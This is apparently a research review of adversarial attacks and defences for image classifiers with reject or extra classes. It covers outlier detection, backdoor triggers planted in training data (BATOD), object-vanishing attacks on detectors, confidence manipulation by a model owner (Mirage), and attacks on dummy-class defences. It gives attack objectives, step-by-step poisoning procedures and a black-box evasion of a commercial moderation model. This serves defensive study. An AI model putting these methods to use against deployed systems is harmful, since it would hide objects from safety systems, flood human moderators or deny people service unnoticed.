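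Neither network had an extra class. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked two detectors that reject low-confidence inputs, both set to accept 95 per cent of valid CIFAR-10 images. One, ODIN, applies a threshold to adjusted softmax probabilities. It caught more than 78 per cent of unaltered outliers from every source. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it missed between 69 and 82 per cent of altered outliers from four image collections, and with a limit of 16/255 it missed at least 97 per cent. Raising the target's probability also raises the confidence that ODIN measures, so the attacker does not need a separate objective for the detector.

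The other was the confident classifier, which missed at most 47.5 per cent. However, its miss rate did not approach 100 per cent even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the perturbation limit. This means the attack failed by the test that Pintor and colleagues later proposed, so the true miss rate is probably higher. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

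The same approach worked on a commercial service. Clarifai's content-moderation model sorts images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. Sehwag and colleagues had no access to its parameters, so they estimated gradients from its confidence scores. They altered 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all initially classified as safe, until the model classified every one as objectionable. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the model's average confidence in the wrong classes was 70 per cent. An attacker could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

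### Adversarial training with a background class

Sehwag and colleagues then extended adversarial training to outliers by adding a "background" class. The network trains on altered valid images with their usual labels and on altered outliers with the background label. They used 5,000 outliers from one collection at a time and attacked the trained network with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Training on 5,000 ImageNet photographs reduced the success rate of attacks using other ImageNet photographs from 44.9 to 7.4 per cent. Training on VOC12 instead of ImageNet reduced it to 15.8 per cent, so the protection partly carried over to a collection the network had not seen. Accuracy on unaltered valid images fell by at most 1 percentage point after training on one collection and by 3.1 points after training on four.

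This defence did much worse in a later test. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network in the same way, with 5,000 outliers randomly drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images. The network accepted as known classes 25.0 per cent of unaltered outliers from six other collections, and 99.98 per cent after an attack with the same perturbation limit.

At least three differences between the tests may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues counted any known label as a success for the attacker, while Sehwag and colleagues counted only the chosen one, so an outlier labelled "cat" instead of "truck" was a failure. Chen and colleagues' attack also had a simpler task, because it only had to lower the probability of the background class. Finally, none of the six test collections had supplied training outliers. Chen and colleagues' count is the relevant one for a defender who wants unrelated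 images rejected, and by that count the defence did not work on these collections.

### How ATOM selects and alters its outliers

Chen and colleagues argue that most random outliers are too easy to be useful. Suppose valid inputs on the line end at 5 and outliers are spread evenly from 6 to 1,000. Only about one outlier in a thousand lies between 6 and 7, where it could help place the boundary. In a network, once an outlier has a 99.9 per cent probability for the extra class, training on it hardly changes the known logits, because their gradients add up to only 0.001. When Chen and colleagues trained a network on random outliers, most of the outliers soon reached this probability.

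Their method, ATOM, therefore selects new outliers before each round of training:

1. Draw N outliers at random from a large collection. For CIFAR-10, N is 400,000.
2. Compute the extra class's probability for each and sort them from lowest to highest. The outliers at the start of the list look most like valid images to the current network.
3. Skip a fraction q of the list, then take the next n outliers. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125 and n is 100,000, so the method skips 50,000 images.
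4. Train the network for one pass on the valid images and the selected outliers.

Step 3 skips the hardest outliers because some of them may not be outliers. After Chen and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection still contained pictures of cats and trucks. With q = 0, the network learned to reject some images that resembled valid ones, and it accepted 36.8 per cent of attacked outliers, compared with 20.6 per cent with q = 0.125. When the outliers were cropped ImageNet photographs, which include fewer such pictures, q = 0 worked best.

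The training objective is an ordinary classification loss on valid images plus a worst-case loss on outliers:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(\tilde x + \delta,\, K+1)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, (x, y) is a valid image with its label, and x̃ is a selected outlier. Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running five steps of PGD on half of the outliers and leaves the other half unaltered. The valid images are also unaltered, so this training does not directly protect them from evasion.

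Training against the worst-case perturbation of each outlier (the inner maximum) pushes the boundary away from the outliers. If inputs lie on a line, with valid inputs ending at 5 and outliers beginning at 6, and the attacker can move an input by at most 0.5, the boundary must lie between 5 and 5.5. If the limit is 1.5, the attacker can move an outlier from 6 to 4.5, where there are valid inputs, so no boundary can stop every attack without rejecting some valid inputs.

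At test time, ATOM rejects an input if the extra class's probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs the most probable known class. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of valid images. ATOM can therefore reject an input even if a known class has the highest probability.

### What each part contributes

The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted, averaged over six collections not used in training. The attack uses 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255 to lower the extra class's probability, or to raise confidence in the known classes if there is no extra class. ACET, a method from Hein and colleagues, trains an ordinary K-class network to have low confidence on altered outliers.

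| Training | Extra class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | No | 3.7 | 99.9 | 49.2 | 100 |
| ACET | No | 12.3 | 74.5 | 50.9 | 76.3 |
| Selected outliers, unaltered | Yes | 1.9 | 99.9 | 36.9 | 100 |
| Random outliers, altered | Yes | 2.7 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| ATOM: selected outliers, altered | Yes | 1.7 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 |

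Without adversarial training, a classifier with one extra class accepted 1.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 outliers as known classes before the attack and 99.9 per cent after it. Good results on ordinary outliers are therefore almost useless for predicting results under attack. A method with five extra classes also failed, accepting 99.98 per cent under attack.

Selecting the outliers roughly halved the acceptance rate under attack, from 44.3 to 20.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3 to 38.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. It made little difference on unattacked CIFAR-10 outliers.

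The second and fourth rows give some evidence about the extra class itself, because both methods trained on altered random outliers from the same collection. Under attack on CIFAR-10, the network with an extra class accepted 44.3 per cent of outliers, compared with 74.5 per cent for ACET. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 6 points. However, the two methods used different losses and batch sizes. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so the 6-point gap may be due to chance.

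ATOM's accuracy on valid CIFAR-10 images was 95.2 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for an ordinary network. If rejected valid images count as errors, the figures are 91.3 per cent for ATOM and 91.8 per cent for the ordinary network. The main drawback was training time, which rose from about 2.5 to 21 hours.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which valid inputs follow a normal distribution in d dimensions and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. They proved that well-placed outliers reduce the number of valid examples needed to find a good ball, and that selection keeps this advantage when most of the outliers are far away. The result assumes that nearly all outliers lie well outside the valid data, with a gap that includes ε√d, the Euclidean length of a change of ε to every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this term is about 1.7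 when ε = 8/255. The number of outliers required can also grow exponentially as the gap widens. The theorem therefore shows why selection can help, but it can't be used to predict how well ATOM will do on photographs.

### How well ATOM's results hold up

A longer attack, with 100 steps and five random starts, weakened ATOM somewhat. The acceptance rate rose from 20.6 to 26.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 38.7 to 45.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The attack lowers the logarithm of the extra class's probability, which has a very small gradient when that probability is close to 1. Using a difference between logits as the objective, as Carlini and Wagner do, would be a useful check on whether the small gradient held the attack back.

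The choice of starting images mattered more. The 20.6 per cent figure is an average over six collections, but an attacker can use the most favourable one. Two of the collections contain similar scenes from a dataset called LSUN. Chen and colleagues cut small patches out of the photographs for one collection and shrank whole photographs for the other. Under the 40-step attack, ATOM accepted 0.4 per cent of the patches and 52.8 per cent of the shrunken photographs. Before the attack, it had accepted less than half a per cent of either, so a test without an attacker did not reveal the difference.

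ATOM's lead over other methods also varied. With a different network architecture, ATOM accepted 33.7 per cent of attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 and ACET accepted 40.2 per cent, a gap of 6.5 points compared with 54 on the original architecture. Training on cropped ImageNet photographs with the original architecture lowered the rates to 7.5 per cent for ATOM and 17.1 per cent for ACET. ACET trained with those photographs did better than ATOM trained with 80 Million Tiny Images, so the choice of outlier collection can matter as much as the method of selecting from it.

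An attacker may not need gradients. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each outlier by applying ordinary distortions, such as blur, noise or fog, at five strengths, and kept the version with the lowest outlier score. ATOM accepted 25.3 per cent of these images on CIFAR-10 and 93.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, this search was far more effective than the gradient attack with its small perturbation limit. The distortions can change an image much more than that limit allows, but an attacker who starts from an outlier often doesn't need to keep the changes small.

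Later work has not settled how much protection adversarial training can give. Reviewing earlier research in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) conclude that small changes to outliers easily defeat many detectors. They say a method called ADT does much better than earlier defences against strong attacks. ADT relies on a discriminator, a network that separates valid inputs from outliers, so its success would not show that an extra class can give the same protection. Lorenz and colleagues still consider a complete defence against unknown and adaptive attacks an open problem.

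Karunanayake and colleagues tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier, but they altered valid images to fool the classifier and did not test attacks that start from outliers. They treat the two kinds of attack as separate problems, because an attack on the classifier follows the gradient of its loss, while an attack on the detector follows the gradient of the outlier score. A detector that catches altered stop signs may therefore still accept an altered billboard, so its designers have to test both.

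## Can an attacker make the classifier reject valid inputs?

A false rejection attack starts from a valid input, such as a real stop sign, and raises the extra class's logit instead of lowering it. Researchers have caused false rejections in outlier detectors, object detectors and networks trained on tampered data. Most of these systems reject inputs using a score rather than a trained extra class, which changes what the attacker has to do.

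### One target for every known class

Against a classifier with an extra class, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \Big(z_{K+1}(x+\delta) - \max_{k \le K} z_k(x+\delta)\Big)$$

This objective does not include the true label, so the same attack works on a stop sign, a speed limit sign or any other known class without the attacker having to choose a target for each. Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change loss gives the same attack when t = K + 1.

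The position of the extra class can also help the attacker. Suppose inputs lie on a line and classes A, B and C have the logits −|x + 6|, −|x| and −|x − 6|, so their typical inputs are at −6, 0 and 6. An extra class with the constant logit −2 wins wherever the input is more than 2 away from all three of these points. An input at −6 has to move by 4 to become B and by 10 to become C, but only by 2 to reach the rejected region. Typical inputs of B and C are also 2 away from rejection. Many designers want the extra class to surround every known class as a protection against evasion, but this also puts a region where inputs are rejected close to every known class, which an attacker can exploit.

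The distance from valid inputs to the rejection region depends on the design. If the extra class won only above 9, the centre of C would be 3 away from that region and the centre of A would be 15 away. The attacker would use the same objective for both classes but would need a much larger perturbation limit for A.

The attacker can also raise log p_{K+1}, the log-probability of the extra class. Its gradient with respect to the extra logit is 1 − p_{K+1}. This gradient is close to 1 for a clear stop sign, so the attack starts with a strong signal, unlike the false acceptance attack on ATOM.

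### Lowering every familiar score

Threshold rejection has no extra logit to raise, so the attacker has to push every known logit below the threshold. Enevoldsen and colleagues call this a false novelty attack. They call the reverse, making an unknown image look known, a false familiarity attack. They expected false novelty to be harder because a false familiarity attack only has to raise one logit above the threshold.

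On the 20-class network they had used for false familiarity, they compared three quantities that a false novelty attack could reduce: the largest logit, the Euclidean norm of the logits, and the sum of the logits' exponentials.

Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and −1 and the threshold is 2. Lowering only the first logit leaves the second above the threshold. An iterative attack can start lowering the second logit once it becomes the largest, but a single-step attack cannot. Reducing the Euclidean length of the logit vector lowers both high logits but also raises the −1 towards zero. Reducing the sum of exponentials lowers all three, with 73 per cent of the weight on the first logit and 27 per cent on the second. No objective was best in all the experiments.

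Which attack did more damage depended on whether the attacker could tell valid (known) images from unknown ones. When the attacker could not and altered every image in the same way, false novelty attacks did more harm than false familiarity attacks. False familiarity attacks raised the scores of known and unknown images together and mostly preserved their order, whereas false novelty attacks lowered the scores of known images more than those of unknown images.

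An informed attacker alters only known images to make them look novel, or only unknown images to make them look familiar. The table shows how often a known image ranked above an unknown one after each attack, compared with 0.83 without an attack.

| Informed attack | Single step | Iterative, ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| False novelty | 0.34 (ε = 0.04) | 0.06 |
| False familiarity | 0.12 (ε = 0.07) | 0.01 |

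False familiarity was easier to produce, as expected, but the iterative false novelty attack also almost reversed the ranking. The informed setting is the realistic one for someone tampering with a real stop sign, who knows it is a sign. The experiment measured the ranking of images, not the share of valid images that a particular threshold would reject.

Part of this result also applies to an extra class. The attack works unchanged on an extra class with a constant logit, which is equivalent to a threshold on the largest logit. Against a trained extra class, the attacker can also raise the extra logit while lowering the leading known one, so the need to lower many logits at once may matter less. But training also changes the known logits and their gradients, so the figure of 0.06 can't be used to predict how often an attack on a trained extra class would succeed.

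### Moving away from the starting image

Many developers now build classifiers on large, public, pretrained vision models. One such model, CLIP, learned from captioned images to convert both pictures and text into lists of numbers called features. A developer can use CLIP to sort pet photographs without training anything, by comparing each photograph's features with those of phrases such as "this is a photo of a beagle". Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that such a system needs an outlier detector, because CLIP recognises far more than pets. The detector in their main tests converts the similarities between an image and the phrases into softmax probabilities, and rejects the image if the largest probability is too low.

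Their attack does not use the detector at all. If f(x) stands for the features of the image x, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two lists of features are. The altered image drifts away from its own starting point, and so usually away from the known class that it belongs to. The attacker needs neither the class names nor the developer's data, and can often guess which public model the developer has downloaded, because a few are far more popular than the rest.

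Inkawhich and colleagues ran 20-step attacks with a limit of 16/255 on four tasks. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of unaltered valid images. The table gives the percentage of altered valid images that the detectors rejected. The single-source attack used the CLIP model whose attacks transferred best, and the three-source attack added a smaller CLIP model and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The transfer figures are averages over CLIP models that the attacker had not used.

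| Task | Full access | Transfer from one model | Transfer from three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 98.7 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| Food | 98.9 | 91.3 | 97.4 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 99.3 | 76.8 | 91.5 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 85.3 | 54.5 | 68.1 |

Random noise of the same strength had very little effect, so the direction of the change caused the rejections. The success rate also depended on the model. On the 100-class task, an attacker with full access to one of the smaller CLIP models caused only about 50 per cent of inputs to be rejected.

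The attack also worked on other kinds of model. On the pets task, a large DINOv2 model with a linear classifier on its features rejected 79 per cent of images made with two CLIP models. It rejected 48 per cent when the developer instead compared each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set. A designer can therefore change the rejection rate considerably without replacing the underlying network.

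Inkawhich and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, turning random noise into images that the detector accepts. With the same two CLIP models as sources, 69 per cent of the noise images got past another CLIP model's detector on the pets task and 83 per cent on the 20 ImageNet classes. False rejections from those sources transferred more often, in 96 and 88 per cent of cases, which is the opposite of the pattern that Enevoldsen and colleagues found. The two sets of target models were not identical, but the difference has a plausible geometric explanation. To cause a false rejection, the image only has to leave its class's region in some direction, whereas the noise has to reach one particular region, and a small difference between networks can make it miss.

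None of these detectors has a trained extra class. But in Inkawhich and colleagues' feature plots, strongly altered photographs had moved far from valid ones and were almost indistinguishable from natural outliers. An extra class trained on natural outliers, using the same fixed features, would probably reject many of the altered photographs too.

### Triggers planted in the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor and then does not need to compute a new perturbation for each input. The attacker adds examples with a particular pattern, the trigger, so that the trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Most backdoors make a network confuse one known class with another, but *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) introduces one, called BATOD, that makes it confuse valid inputs with outliers.

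The attacker in their tests controls 10 per cent of the training set and has no access to the victim's network. BATOD plants "out-triggers", which make valid images look like outliers, in four steps:

1. Train a substitute network on the available data.
2. For each known class, use the substitute to find a pattern that lowers its confidence to just above one half without changing the label. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255.
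3. Add the pattern to a few training images of that class. Put K copies of each altered image into the training set, each with a different one of the K known labels.
4. After the victim has trained on this data, add the pattern to any valid image that the system should reject.

The contradictory labels in step 3 are essential. If the altered images kept their correct labels, the network would learn to classify them confidently, and the trigger would have the opposite effect. Because the altered images carry every label equally often, the network does best by giving each class a probability of 1/K, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. A detector that rejects low-confidence inputs then treats an image with the trigger as an outlier.

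BATOD also has "in-triggers", which make outliers look valid. It plants them in heavily distorted training images that keep their known labels. Taghavi and Mirzaei tested both types of trigger on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, by measuring how often a random valid image scored as more valid than a random outlier. This happened 84.1 per cent of the time without triggers and 2.3 per cent when both valid images and outliers carried triggers. Under nine earlier backdoor attacks, the rate was between 44 and 60 per cent. Seven methods for removing backdoors raised BATOD's rate only to between 9 and 16 per cent.

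The result with out-triggers alone matters most for false rejection, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 8.4 per cent in one comparison and 2.8 per cent in another. Both figures are low enough to show that the out-triggers work by themselves. The network still assigned 79.3 per cent of triggered images to the correct known class, compared with 90.5 per cent of clean ones, so testing the labels alone would reveal only part of the damage.

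BATOD attacks confidence scores. If the classifier has an extra class instead, an attacker who can choose training labels could simply give the triggered images the extra label, without making K copies with contradictory labels. The main obstacle would be getting enough data into the training set, since BATOD replaces about a tenth of it.

An attacker may force false rejections to overload a system rather than to hide one object. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes work by Tobias Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which outsiders use poisoned data or triggers to make a classifier abstain on many inputs. The system must then send those inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, which costs money and delays decisions. Researchers have also made the safety filters of language models block harmless requests.

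### Hiding objects from a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene. It considers many candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest. Many detectors discard these by assigning them to a background class. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) describes the detection task on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, as having 80 object classes and one background class.

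False rejection is particularly hard to notice in an object detector, because a detector that assigns a stop sign's box to the background produces no output for it, just as it does for empty sky. A classifier that labels the stop sign "not a sign" at least produces an answer that an operator could log or check.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, tested an attack that makes all objects vanish. In their description, a detector gives every candidate box an objectness probability, its estimate that the box contains a real object. One minus this probability plays much the same role as the probability of an extra class. The attack lowers the detector's objectness loss L_obj for a false description of the scene, ∅, which contains no objects:

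$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{obj}}(x_n, \varnothing))\big)$$

Replacing the minus sign with a plus makes the detector report objects that do not exist. An attacker can therefore cause false rejection or false acceptance with the same loss by optimizing it in opposite directions.

The table gives the mean average precision on VOC, another standard set of photographs. This score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds, locates and labels objects. The perturbation limit was about 8/255. The mislabelling attack targeted the most likely wrong label.

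| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | False objects | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 |
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 |

The vanishing attack lowered Faster R-CNN's precision more than the other attacks did. It was the least damaging attack on both SSD detectors, but they still lost more than 90% of their original precision. A drop in precision alone does not show that objects vanished, because wrong labels and false objects lower it too. Chow and colleagues also counted detections for three of the detectors, and the vanishing attack greatly reduced the number at every confidence threshold.

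Chow and colleagues describe a universal perturbation, which is possible because all objects share a single target. An attacker computes it once from a training set and then adds it to any image to hide its objects. The attacks were less reliable without access to the target detector. In one example, a vanishing attack made for SSD300 also hid everything from SSD512, which has a similar design, but did not have the same effect on YOLOv3.

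Researchers define a successful vanishing attack differently. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites one definition that requires the attack to suppress every box in an image. Chow and colleagues measure the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. An attack that hides nine of ten detected pedestrians fails by the first definition and scores 90 per cent by the second.

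The detectors in these tests are now old, but newer designs are also vulnerable. Detection transformers use attention, which lets each part of an image draw on information from other parts. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) developed an attack for these detectors in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) went further in *Corrupting Attention* by disrupting the attention directly. Their attack, with a limit of 8/255 and ten steps, reduced the mean average precision of one detection transformer on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97, and that of a stronger one from 56.8 to 1.44. Its objective contains no term for missing objects, so these results reflect a general collapse of detection and not a pure vanishing attack.

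Backdoors can also hide objects. *DETOUR* (2026) defines a disappearance attack that hides one chosen class, such as people, and another that hides every object in the image.

### When the owner causes the rejections

A classifier's owner may benefit when it rejects valid inputs. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. Its model returns "uncertain" for these people. The lender then sends them into a long review that many will abandon, so a regulator who counts refusals sees nothing unusual.

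Their attack, Mirage, retrains a model so that it is unsure about a chosen group but still predicts the right answer. The model rejects an input when its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. Outside the chosen group, training uses the ordinary classification loss. Inside it, training pulls the model's probabilities towards

$$t(k) = \begin{cases} \beta + \dfrac{1-\beta}{K} & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct class} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\beta}{K} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

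where β sets how far the correct class stays ahead. For a loan that the applicant will either repay or not, K is 2. With β = 0.2, the correct outcome gets 60 per cent and the wrong one 40. If the lender sends every case below 70 per cent to review, the whole group goes there, even though the model predicts their repayments as well as before.

The table shows the effect on overall accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

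| Task | Chosen group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 91.7 | 91.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0 | 84.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Willow trees | 84.0 | 83.9 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

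Accuracy hardly changes, so an audit that checks only accuracy would miss the attack. Calibration error rises in every case, because the model's confidence on the chosen group is far below its accuracy on that group.

Mirage manipulates confidence, but Rabanser and colleagues also prove a result that applies directly to an extra class. A network's owner can choose a region defined by ranges of certain input features, such as age and credit score, and build a second network that adds fixed non-negative amounts to the logits inside that region and leaves outputs outside it unchanged. The result holds for any logit, so an owner could add a large amount to the extra class's logit alone and make the classifier reject everyone in the region.

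As a defence, Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure the model's calibration on a set of reference cases. Because the owner might supply false confidence scores or refuse to reveal the model, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The owner commits to a particular model and proves that its calibration error on the reference cases is below an agreed limit, without revealing the model's parameters to the auditor. For a classifier with an extra class, the reference cases would need correct labels, and a confident rejection of a valid applicant would then count as an error.

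The proof is practical for small models. For the loan model, it took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case. The proof took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph for the age model, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days if the proofs were run one at a time.

A high calibration error can be unintentional, so a failed audit justifies further investigation but does not prove intent. The audit can also miss the attack if the reference set includes few people from the chosen group, because the classifier's low confidence on them then barely affects the measured error. In tests, the attack became harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the reference set.

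## What happens when extra classes are mapped back to known ones?

The dummy-class design pairs each known class with a dummy class and outputs the known class whenever its dummy scores highest. It performed very well under standard attacks, but those attacks treat an image as misclassified once it leaves the true class, even if it has only moved to that class's dummy. Under an attack that avoids both classes, the measured robust accuracy of a leading version fell from 58.61 to 29.52 per cent. Without dummy classes, the same training method achieves higher robust accuracy than this.

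### Why give altered images classes of their own?

Adversarial training, which keeps the original labels on altered images, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. A ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, can reach about 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training but only 82.92 per cent after adversarial training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the shared label causes this loss, because an image and its altered version may differ too much to belong in one class.

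To look for evidence, they trained networks with four methods. PGD-AT is the plain form of adversarial training. TRADES also penalises the network when a small change near a boundary alters its output, MART treats images the network already gets wrong differently, and Cons-AT trains the network to give similar outputs for attacked versions of the same image. Up to 40 per cent of the adversarial examples in a ten-step PGD test fooled all four networks. Each network failed on 46 to 48 per cent of the test images, so if the failures had been independent, only about 5 per cent of the images would have fooled all four. Examples that fooled one network also tended to fool the other three.

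The overlap shows that the four methods share a weakness, but not that the shared label causes it. Some images are hard to classify even without an attack. The four networks mislabelled between 17 and 22 per cent of the original test images, and these probably make up part of the 40 per cent.

An earlier defence, Target Training, gives an attack a nearby "wrong" class from which the system can recover the right one. Lindqvist (2020) proposed it in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, and Lindqvist (2021) describes the procedure in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*. Every training image appears twice, once with its own label k and once with label K + k, and the system adds the probabilities of the two labels when it classifies a new image. An attack that minimises the change to an image should end in class K + k, because the training data contain an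 identical image with that label.

Lindqvist reports 84.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, slightly above the 84.3 per cent that an ordinary network achieved without an attack. But the defence works only if the attacker treats class K + k as different from class k.

### How DUCAT trains its dummy classes

DUCAT, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains the dummy classes mainly on adversarial examples. Its labels are "two-hot", meaning they can split the probability between a known class and its dummy. The targets for an image of class y are as follows.

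| Training image | Target for class y | Target for its dummy, K + y |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | β₁ | 1 − β₁ |
| Altered | 1 − β₂ | β₂ |

The main experiments use β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 1, so only unaltered images have a label split between two classes. With three known classes, an unaltered image of class 1 has the target (0.75, 0, 0, 0.25, 0, 0), and its altered version has the target (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The loss weights both kinds of image equally.

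Wang and colleagues also tried giving unaltered images the undivided target (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network then did very well on unaltered images and under the ten-step attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under a different attack. They conclude that the network had memorised the training attack, and that the divided label helps by training the network to associate each class with its dummy.

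The timing of the dummy labels also matters. On CIFAR-10, DUCAT adds them at epoch 105 of 130, after a long period of ordinary adversarial training. Adding them at epoch 100 instead opened a gap of up to 20 points between robust accuracy under the training attack and under the stronger test. An owner can also add DUCAT to an existing network, since only the last layer doubles in size.

If g is the output with the highest logit, the final label is

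$$\hat y = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le K \\ g - K & \text{if } g > K \end{cases}$$

This is the same as giving each known class the larger of two logits:

$$u_k(x) = \max\big(z_k(x),\, z_{K+k}(x)\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_{k \le K} u_k(x)$$

The finished system is therefore a K-class classifier with no reject option. Every input in a dummy region still gets a known label, so a dummy class cannot separate two known classes with a region that belongs to neither, as a reject class could. Enlarging the region labeled "stop" means shrinking the region of another sign.

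### How an ordinary attack ends in the wrong place

Suppose K is 3 and the true class is 1. After a few steps of an attack, the logits are z₁ = 2, z₂ = 2.5 and z₄ = 3, and the other three are much lower. An ordinary attack would count as successful here because class 4, not class 1, has the highest logit. But class 4 is the dummy of class 1, so the system subtracts 3 and reports class 1, leaving the final label unchanged.

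Wang and colleagues relied mainly on AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. All four pursue the condition

$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i < 0$$

which treats the dummy K + y as a wrong answer.

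One fault is stopping the attack too soon, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the known classes A and B again have the logits −x and x, and let their dummies have the logits 1 − 0.5x and 1 + 0.5x. Class B has the largest logit when x is above 2, B's dummy from 0 to 2, A's dummy from −2 to 0, and A below −2. Starting from x = 3, an attack reaches B's dummy after a move of 1. If it stops there, the final label is still B, however large the perturbation limit. If it continues, it reaches A's dummy after a move of 3 and the label changes to A. Without the dummy classes, the boundary between A and B would also be at 0, so adding them gives B no protection.

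The attack can also move an image in the wrong direction. If the logits for classes 1, 2 and 4 are 2, 2.5 and 3, where class 4 is the dummy class, their softmax probabilities are 18.6, 30.7 and 50.6 per cent. To increase the ordinary cross-entropy loss for class 1, the attack lowers z₁ and raises every other logit in proportion to its probability. It therefore raises z₄ more than z₂, and more steps may take the image deeper into the dummy class.

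### An objective that avoids both correct answers

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, start from the final label. It is wrong only when the winning output is neither y nor K + y, so the attacker needs

$$\max(z_y, z_{K+y}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,K+y\}} z_i < 0$$

In the example, the left side is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the attack has not yet succeeded. To succeed, the attacker must get both z₁ and z₄ below some other logit. That logit can belong to a known class or to its dummy, since predicting class 5 would also produce the wrong label 2.

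If m stands for the largest of the other logits, the left side can be written as

$$w\,(z_y - m) + (1-w)(z_{K+y} - m)$$

where w is 1 if z_y is larger than z_{K+y} and 0 otherwise. An attack that used this directly would work on only one of the two correct classes at a time. While it lowered z₄, z₁ could rise and take its place. DAWA therefore replaces the abrupt switch with a smooth weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{K+y})}}$$

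The constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts toward the larger logit. With c = 2 and a logit difference of 2 − 3 = −1, the true class has a weight of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 and its dummy 0.88, so the attack mainly targets the dummy but also the true class.

DAWA then replaces the two differences with cross-entropy losses, and the attacker tries to raise

$$L = w\,\ell\!\left(\frac{z}{s},\, y\right) + (1-w)\,\ell\!\left(\frac{z}{s},\, K+y\right)$$

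where ℓ(z, k) is the cross-entropy loss for class k and s is the gap between the two highest logits. Dividing by s reduces the damage that rounding errors do to the gradient. The attack treats w and s as constants within each step. Here s is 0.5, so the three leading logits become 4, 5 and 6.

The next table shows how changing each logit in the example affects the loss under each objective. A positive number means that raising the logit raises the loss.

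| Objective | z₁ (true class) | z₂ (wrong class) | z₄ (true class's dummy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.81 | +0.31 | +0.51 |
| DAWA with c = 2 | −0.06 | +0.49 | −0.43 |

Both objectives lower z₁ and raise z₂, but only DAWA lowers z₄. The attacker changes pixels and cannot set the logits one by one, so the actual changes in the logits depend on the network.

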